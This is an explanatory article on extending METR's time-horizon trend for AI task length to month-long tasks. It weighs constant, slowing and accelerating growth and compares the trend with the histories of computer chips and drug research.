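# Extrapolating AI capability trends to month-long tasks: will the growth rate hold?

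## How a capability curve is extended to month-long tasks

To forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), researchers often give the same tests to AI systems from different years, draw a line through the results and extend it to estimate when it will reach a level that matters. Since 2025, the best-known line of this kind has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit institute in Berkeley, California. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs for the same work. That length rose from about two seconds in 2019 to more than three working days in late 2026. Most people who extend the line want to know when it will reach a month.

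To extend the line, forecasters usually assume that it will keep rising at the same percentage rate. Critics answer that the easy improvements come first and that many technologies slowed down after a fast start. The disagreement is about the growth rate, which is estimated from two statistical fits.

### From test results to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as guessing which of four files holds a password, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years of experience on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times on a task as its length. Each model tried each task about eight times.

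Models fail more often on longer tasks. A logistic regression turns that pattern into a curve for each model:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. The regression finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So the model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

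The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 at x = ln 4, the 80% horizon is h · exp(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. The two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR (2026) notes that the two estimates are not fully independent because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

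A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. In a proper month-long task, the later steps would depend on what the earlier ones turned up, so nobody could simply split the work among several people.

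### From horizons to dates

The forecast comes from a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date and ran a straight line through the logarithms:

log h(t) = log h₀ + r·t, which is the same as h(t) = h₀ · exp(r·t)

The slope r is the exponential growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. A doubling time of seven months, roughly what they found for 2019 to 2025, means an r of 0.099 per month and a horizon that grows 3.3-fold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, which means an r of 0.19 per month and tenfold growth in a year.

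Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiples. The line is straight because r stayed roughly constant over the period the data cover. The regression does not guarantee that r will stay constant after the last data point, so anyone who extends the line must add that premise, called the constant-exponent assumption, separately.

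METR defends its choice of an exponential curve on the grounds that it fits the 2019–2025 data closely (R² of at least 0.96) with only two parameters, while linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fit poorly. With data from just 12 leading models, a more flexible curve would probably fit noise. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, because its early part looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but they don't show that there isn't one, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

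Month-long tasks are also much longer than the tasks in the data. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. METR warns that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.

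### Why a month

The choice of a one-month target goes back to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and people tend to ask whether a system has it or not. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) instead proposed a scale, on which a t-AGI outperforms most experts at most intellectual tasks when each expert has time t to work on them. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and spot ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-day AGI can develop new apps and review scientific papers. A one-month AGI can found a startup, write an operating system and make new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI can do basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

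Kwa and colleagues took the month from this scale and added another reason for choosing it. A new employee takes about a month to settle in and start being worth their salary, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the background knowledge of a workplace as a person does. They counted the month as 167 working hours. Their target requires only that a system succeed half the time on software tasks, while Ngo's requires it to beat most experts at most things.

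Tasks that take a month can differ enormously, and a single time horizon averages over those differences. In the discussion under Ngo's post, one commenter compared summarising a 10,000-page book with a month of original research on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the research was out of reach for language models without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, though he expected the milestones to be closer together than one would otherwise think.

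### Constant, falling and rising growth

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. Then N doublings take

T = D · (q^N − 1)/(q − 1)

and for q = 1, the constant case, simply T = D·N. Solving for the horizon gives

h(t) = h₀ · (1 + (q − 1)·t/D)^(ln 2/ln q)

If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The growth rate keeps falling, and the horizon grows as a power of time, without a ceiling. If q is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, so growth is superexponential and the horizon becomes infinite after D/(1 − q) months, where D is the length of the first doubling. With a first doubling of seven months and each later one 10% shorter, that happens after 70 months. An infinite horizon would only mean that a system can do tasks of any length that people can do. Some forecasters do expect doublings to speed up.

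A logistic curve behaves differently, because it has a ceiling K:

h(t) = K/(1 + exp(−r·(t − t*)))

The logistic curve's growth rate at any moment is r·(1 − h/K), and the curve stops steepening at date t*, when it reaches half the ceiling. The formula implies that early data are of little use for estimating the ceiling. At a horizon of 59 minutes, about where the best public model stood in March 2025, growth would run at 99.7% of its full rate if the ceiling were 334 hours (two months of work) and at 99.4% if it were 160 hours. No measurement of time horizons could distinguish these rates. Yet with the 334-hour ceiling, AI reaches month-long tasks only one doubling time later than on a pure exponential, while with the 160-hour ceiling it never reaches them, because a month of work is 167 hours.

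The effect of gradual changes on dates can be calculated. An increase from 59 minutes to 167 hours, or a month of work, is a factor of 170, which is 7.4 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of a public model in November 2026 at 27 hours. That is 2.6 doublings short of a month of work and 6.2 short of a year (2,000 hours).

| From | To | First doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
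|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | 167 hours | 7 months | 38 months | 52 months | 72 months |
| 27 hours | 167 hours | 3.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 27 hours | 167 hours | 7 months | 17 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| 27 hours | 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 27 hours | 2,000 hours | 7 months | 34 months | 43 months | 57 months |

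Under the three assumptions, a projection made in March 2025 reached month-long tasks in May 2028, July 2029 or March 2031. That spread of almost three years came entirely from small changes in a rate that nobody could check. Starting from November 2026 at the recent pace, the three dates fall less than two months apart, around September 2027. The choice of starting doubling time now matters more, since using 7 months instead of 3.6 moves the date to about June 2028. For year-long tasks, the assumptions again make a large difference, with a full year between the fast case and the slow one.

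Even a drastic slowdown would not put month-long tasks far off. If exponential growth ended today and the horizon gained only 27 hours every 3.6 months, it would still reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in 19 months. Reaching 2,000 hours at that pace would take about 22 years.

### The low-hanging-fruit objection

The general form of the objection applies to any technology. Researchers first make the improvements that give the most gain for the least effort, so later improvements take more effort for the same gain. Unless effort grows to match, r falls. This is plausible, but too vague to be of much use, because it would have been just as plausible in 2019 or 2023 and it doesn't predict when r will fall. Some facts about AI make the case much stronger.

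An increase in task length from one minute to two takes up the same height on METR's chart as an increase from 80 hours to 160. There is no reason why the two steps should need the same amount of work, and Ngo listed several reasons why the longer one should need more. Staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people, and the longer a task runs, the further a model gets from the situations in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

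Past growth was also helped by a rapid increase in the computing power used for training, which may not continue at the same rate. That computing power rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the leading models of 2025. It doubled every six to ten months, while the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues were unsure whether the world could supply many more such increases within five years. They therefore expected some slowing, partly offset by better algorithms.

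The recent acceleration may not last. Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which rewards a model for getting the right result at the end. Kwa and colleagues considered the possibility that this was "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", after which growth would slow again, but they thought it more likely that such training would raise the long-run rate. If it was a one-time boost, extending the 3.6-month doubling time would wrongly assume that the boost continues, and it would be safer to extrapolate from the older seven-month figure.

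The argument for a slowdown is serious because each doubling may be harder than the last, the inputs behind earlier doublings may run short, and the fastest stretch of the trend may be the least repeatable. The smooth record so far doesn't rule this out, because a curve that later levels off can look much like an exponential at first. But researchers must have used up plenty of easy improvements between 2019 and 2026, and new kinds of improvement kept replacing them while the growth rate went up. The table also shows that if each doubling takes 10% longer from now on, the nearer target of month-long tasks arrives less than a month later. A critic who thinks month-long tasks are many years away has to expect a much more abrupt slowdown, such as a ceiling below 167 hours.

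A different complaint is often confused with this one. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real jobs. METR acknowledges that a computer program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. This complaint concerns what h measures. If real work is harder than the test tasks by a fixed factor, the line shifts down but its slope stays the same.

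Doubt about the growth rate affects a forecast much more than doubt about the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated both effects for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the trend reached a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon added 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time added another 4.8. Even a tenfold overstatement of the horizon would add only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. The two doubts are also independent. Witkin could be right that the tasks are contrived even if r stays constant, and r could fall on realistic tasks too.

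The realism of the tests affects the slope if the gap between tests and real work keeps widening. Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap does keep widening, citing figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. If Naam is right, the time horizon on real work grows more slowly than the one on METR's chart, even if researchers never run out of easy improvements.

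## METR's 2025 forecast of month-long tasks, and what happened next

METR's forecast exists in two versions. Kwa, West and colleagues published the first, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in March 2025. It estimated that the time horizon doubles every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249) and would reach one month in late 2029. The revised version, which has the word "Software" in its title, estimated a doubling time of 207 days (166 to 240) and a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Both versions start with GPT-2 in 2019.

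### The tasks and the people who timed them

The 170 tasks come from three sets. Ninety-seven are from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven are from RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The remaining 66 are single steps in a programmer's work and take at most 30 seconds. In one nine-minute task, the model has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 by writing custom GPU code.

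People made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other participants' times. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Since the researchers averaged only the successful times, a task that half the people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks because they had no usable timings for them.

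Most of these people were also new to the material. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. A one-hour task on METR's chart therefore takes a capable newcomer roughly an hour, but might take a regular employee only a few minutes.

Most of the models worked inside a simple program that let them run Python code and type commands. GPT-2 could not take in enough text for this, so the researchers gave it zero on the longer tasks without running them. They did run GPT-3, and it failed every task longer than a minute. On the original tasks, the first version of GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about five minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 59 minutes.

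The researchers also sorted failed runs by type of failure, 31 from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it failed were harder. Stopping a model from repeating failed actions is a good example of an easy gain that a developer can make only once, but many more improvements followed.

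### Why the forecast used six years of data

Kwa and colleagues first measured only nine models from 2023 and 2024, on the two sets of longer tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the time horizon doubled about every six months, but with the 2024 models alone, it doubled about every three. The estimated growth rate depended too much on which models they included to be a sound basis for a forecast.

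METR extended the record into the past by writing 66 very short tasks, which let it also measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These models score zero on anything longer. In the March 2025 version, the full record gave a doubling time of 212 days, and the 2023–2025 models without the short tasks gave 191 days. The two estimates agreed well, and METR based its forecast mainly on the longer record.

Fitting the trend to six years of data was a sensible way to reduce noise, but a long record is the better guide only if the growth rate has been constant. If growth had recently sped up, the fit would hide the change by averaging it with the slower years before. METR saw that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line and wrote that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but with so few models, it could not tell a real change from noise.

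### From 59 minutes to a month

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach a month of work. At 207 days per doubling, that would take about 1,530 days, from February 2025 to May 2029. The paper's own trend line is fitted to all the models and lies below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so extending it gives a somewhat later date.

To estimate the uncertainty in the date, METR recalculated it 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. It resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models, tried ten combinations of settings for the statistical fit, and multiplied each human completion time by a random factor to simulate the variation among people. The choice of tasks and random variation between individual runs mattered most. In the paper's first version, the combined 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

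A range of a little over two years looks narrow for a forecast of this kind because all the calculations vary the estimate of the past growth rate but then assume that rate continues. METR said its analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which account for "the majority of our uncertainty". The interval therefore covers only uncertainty about the growth rate up to early 2025.

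METR ran the same calculation using only the 2024–2025 models. This gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028, well before the dates in the main forecast. METR trusted this result much less because it was based on only six models.

METR's discussion of future progress also leaned towards faster growth. Besides the likely boost from reinforcement learning, METR thought AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. There was also room to spend more on each attempt, since more than 80% of successful runs had cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would be paid for the same work. METR left these factors out of its main forecast because it could not reliably quantify them.

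### What critics made of the chart

The software engineer Steve Newman explained the method's appeal in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for long-range forecasts because a test hard enough to challenge the AI of 2027 or 2035 does not exist yet. METR measured every task by how long it takes a person, so it could put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale even though no single test suits both. Someone still has to build harder tasks as models improve, and this became a serious problem in 2026.

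In May 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human working time is a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for a machine. They granted that some of the work made sense, but thought people had concluded far too much from an intriguing graph. They objected in particular to a claim that within 12 months AI would be able to do most messy tasks of over an hour.

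The data partly support this. The logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rate on METR's tasks. But even after allowing for length, models tended to fail at the same tasks (the correlation between models was 0.40), so something other than length was also making those tasks hard. The relationship holds for software, but that doesn't mean it holds for law or biology.

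Marcus and Davis were also right to doubt the 12-month claim. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a March 2026 study of code that recent AI systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Ten months after the claim, AI was still failing at a good deal of ordinary work by the standards of human reviewers, even though many SWE-bench problems take less than an hour. On METR's own messier tasks, AI succeeded less often than on the cleaner ones, but its success rate had risen about as fast.

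But their complaint, like Witkin's, is about the scale, not the growth rate. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa responded to misreadings of the work in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which covers both the measure's limits and its core finding. METR had already explained in the 2025 paper that it trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a sample of unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon alike.

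### A new set of tasks and a steeper line

That defence was tested the same month, when METR replaced its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. If the errors had been the same for all the models, every horizon would have moved in the same direction. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend line became steeper.

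| Tasks | Models released | Days per doubling | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, March 2025 version | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 | 171–249 |
| Original suite | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 | 162–223 |
| Original suite | since 2023 | 165 | 129–211 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Original suite | since 2024 | 109 | not given |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 | not given |

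METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when it changed its task suite. No AI system had improved between the two estimates, so this part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks and, to a lesser extent, from a slightly different selection of models. METR chose the added tasks without a rigid rule and thinks they probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, but it considers the new suite better overall.

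However, this doesn't explain the rest of the speed-up. On the original tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole record, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. On the new suite, it is 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024. More recent models improved faster on both suites. The average doubling time over the full period hardly changed, because METR had to keep the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The points did fit a straight line slightly less well.

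The growth rate was not constant, although the forecast assumed it was. The six-year average was accurate, but it no longer described current progress by the time METR extrapolated from it.

### Horizons near the limit of the tests

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at a doubling time of 3.6 months. In early March, METR corrected its estimates after finding a mistake in the statistical fit.

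The interval was so wide because METR's suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do, and locating a 50% point requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Small differences on those few tasks changed the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that errors in the human times probably made the best models' horizons too long, and that the estimates should perhaps be cut by 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% was possible.

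Even so, the February results led Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, to raise her forecast. She had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, but within weeks she decided this was too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) found it hard to believe that after ten more months at the recent pace, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, on software tasks like those in METR's suite. She also suspected her colleagues would struggle to produce enough such tasks to measure it.

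The measuring problem got worse in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's result at the upper edge of the range, around 16 hours. The same day, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it would have been hard to tell a model with a 40-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon.

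This kind of limit can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate progress. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few long ones and may be far too high. If METR had stopped reporting values beyond the reliable range, the chart would have appeared to level off even though the models were still improving.

### The forecast against the results of November 2026

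On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), both from a new set of longer tasks. These figures allow a rough test of the 2025 forecast, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon expected by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| First doubling 207 days, each later one 10% longer | 7 hours |
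| Every doubling 207 days | 8 hours |
| First doubling 207 days, each later one 10% shorter | 11 hours |
| Every doubling 104 days, the rate for 2024 models in the March 2025 version | 67 hours |

The measured 27 hours is more than three times what the main forecast implied. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would not have reached 27 hours until November 2027, so progress ran about a year ahead. A gradual speed-up of 10% per doubling would not explain the gap either. The 2024-only trend overshot, but it was slightly closer than the main forecast on a logarithmic scale.

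This comparison is approximate because the tasks changed between the two dates, and errors in the task lengths could also affect it. But growth would still be faster than forecast if the 27 hours were cut by 60%, the largest reduction METR could not rule out for the earlier suite. That would leave 11 hours, above the 8 hours that a constant rate implied.

The same change of tasks makes it hard to tell which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer. The 27 hours is near the 24 she had abandoned and far below the 100 she replaced it with, but her second forecast was for tasks like the old ones, and a model may well have a different horizon on each set. Nor does the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November show that progress slowed to barely more than one doubling in nine months. The two figures come from different task suites, and the interval around the 12-hour estimate includes 27 hours.

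A doubling time of 110 days is almost the same as the original suite's 109 days for models released since 2024, and longer than Time Horizon 1.1's 89 days for the same period. It seems more likely that the growth rate rose once, around 2024, than that it keeps rising. But the three figures come from different sets of tasks, so a moderate further rise or fall since then could easily go unnoticed.

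The low-hanging-fruit objection implied a slowdown, but growth has sped up so far. Someone who had applied the objection to METR's line in March 2025 would have expected a horizon below 8 hours by now, which would have been too low. The speed-up also contradicts the assumption of a constant exponent, and it gives little assurance about the next change. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach one month around September 2027. That is more than a year before the start of the 80% interval in the first version, and within the period favoured by the less trusted 2024–2025 trend.

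The 27-hour figure covers only tasks whose answers can be checked. It is a fair test of the 2025 forecast, which was about software tasks that a computer could score. But a month of research also includes deciding what is worth doing, so METR added tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

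A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Developers can score a program by running tests, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear, and people may still disagree about it. Developers can therefore collect far more training signal for coding than for choosing a project. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised by the weaker results and welcomed the more open-ended tests.

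Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The weak results on judgment show that AI could reach a one-month horizon on checkable software tasks and still be unable to run a month-long research project. It is unclear how long that gap would last, because METR has no six-year record of performance on judgment tasks from which to estimate a growth rate.

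## Computer chips and drug discovery: what it costs to keep a trend going

The low-hanging-fruit objection is about the effort behind progress, but METR's chart shows only results, and covers only seven years. Testing the objection requires a record of both effort and progress, preferably over several decades. Economists have compiled such records for some older technologies. Computer chips are the best-known case of a growth rate that held for decades, and medicines are the best-known case of research that kept getting more expensive.

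### Growth as productivity times effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the number of researchers, and research productivity is the growth that each of them contributes. If 100 plant breeders raise the yield of a crop by 2% a year, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If the same 2% later takes 200 breeders, research productivity has halved. Crop yields would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

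Nobody observes research productivity directly. It is calculated as whatever number makes the two sides of the equation equal, so the equation is true by definition and doesn't explain why productivity changes. Productivity falls if the easy discoveries run out, but also if researchers duplicate each other's work or spend more of their time on paperwork.

Still, the equation turns the low-hanging-fruit objection into something researchers can measure. Suppose research productivity falls by a factor of q each time the technology doubles. If effort rises by the same factor, the growth rate stays constant. If effort stays fixed, each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, so this is the same q as in the formula for slowing growth.

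### Eighteen times the researchers

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He revised this in 1975 to every two years, and the revised version became known as Moore's law. A doubling every two years means a growth rate of ln 2 divided by 2, or 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

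"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers from spending, because they could not be counted directly. It adds up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and divides it by the wages of skilled workers, which removes the part of the increase that only reflects higher pay. By 2014, this "effective" number of researchers was 18 times as large as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate of chip density had not changed, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, which is almost 7% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

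Research effort grew almost 7% a year while transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last, which puts q at about 1.14 for chips. By the formula for slowing growth, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, instead of more than 20. They would have risen about a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold.

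That calculation assumes productivity fell because each new generation of chips was harder to design and make than the last. If it fell partly because too many people were working on the same problems, it would have fallen less with a smaller workforce. But crowding probably doesn't explain most of an 18-fold fall, because making transistors smaller kept requiring new materials and new ways of printing patterns on silicon, and the machines that print them became extremely complicated.

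For more than 40 years, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more and more work, but the number kept doubling every two years. Companies kept paying for the extra work, which they could afford because each generation of chips opened up new markets. A forecast in 1980 that the growing difficulty would soon end the trend would have been wrong.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Yields of major US crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. They also calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. A follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, used the same method and found falling research productivity in China and Germany too.

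### What slowed in computer chips

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors also made programs run faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of switching cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, by a factor of k. C and V each fall by k, and f can rise by k because the signals have less far to go. Power per transistor then falls by k², while k² times as many transistors fit into the same area. The chip gets faster and holds more transistors, but each square millimetre gives off no more heat than before. This is called Dennard scaling.

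Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off, and lowering the switching threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leak roughly tenfold. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, shrinking each dimension by a factor of k no longer reduces the power per transistor, and heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k². Fitting twice as many transistors in the same area then produces twice the heat.

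In 2001, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that if the trend continued, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as a rocket nozzle by 2010. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 25 million cycles per second in 1989 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 150-fold increase. The company then cancelled a planned 4-billion-cycle-per-second version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 billion.

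Designers put the extra transistors into additional cores, which are separate processors on one chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can't make it more than ten times faster. John Hennessy and David Patterson tracked the speed of single processors for their textbook *Computer Architecture*:

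| Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Someone who extended the 1986–2003 trend in 2003 would have expected processors to become about 530 times faster by 2018, but they became about nine times faster. Growth slowed even though it had been steady for seventeen years. Gelsinger's heat figures were a better warning of this than the speed curve.

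Designers also turned to specialised chips. A graphics processor has thousands of simple cores. Most office software gets little use from them, but they are ideal for training neural networks, because training consists mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time. AI therefore kept benefiting from extra transistors after ordinary programs had largely stopped getting faster.

Whether growth in transistor counts has slowed depends on what you call a chip. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, which matches the old rate of one doubling every two years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, with a combined area more than 100 times that of the 4004. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

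Whether Moore's law held after 2004 depends on the measure. Transistors per product kept growing at the earlier rate, transistors per area grew more slowly, and growth in the speed of a single processor collapsed. These measures had risen together for so long that people often treated them as one trend. Similarly, AI's performance on checkable software work and its research judgment could improve at different rates.

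### Drugs per billion dollars

The usual chart of drug research plots productivity directly, as the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year per billion dollars of the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors, found that this number had halved about every nine years since 1950, and named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold, which matches 60 years of halving every nine years.

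Spending on drug research grew exponentially, about as fast as productivity fell, so the number of new drugs per year stayed about level. Bernard Munos, a former drug industry strategist, found in 2009 that companies had produced new drugs at a nearly constant rate for almost 60 years. In chips, research effort grew at a rate similar to that of drug spending but kept up a doubling every two years.

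The decline is surprising because most of the steps in drug research became far cheaper. Scannell and his co-authors noted that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a large collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. These measures improved at least as fast as chips did, while the cost of a finished drug rose.

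One of the four main causes the paper discusses is the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if each had to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. Drug companies face a similar problem because old medicines keep working and become cheap after their patents expire. A new blood pressure drug has to beat several good, very cheap ones, and showing a small advantage over them takes a large, expensive trial.

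Regulators also became more cautious. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Regulators usually tighten rules after a disaster but rarely loosen them when nothing goes wrong.

The other two causes lie within the industry. Companies tended to "throw money at it", hiring more people in the hope of beating competitors to the market, which lowers the number of drugs per dollar even if the science is as fruitful as ever. They also put too much faith in basic biology and mass screening. Earlier researchers had tested fairly few compounds in animals, and sometimes soon afterwards in people, whereas later researchers tested huge numbers against a single protein they believed caused the disease. That belief was often wrong or incomplete.

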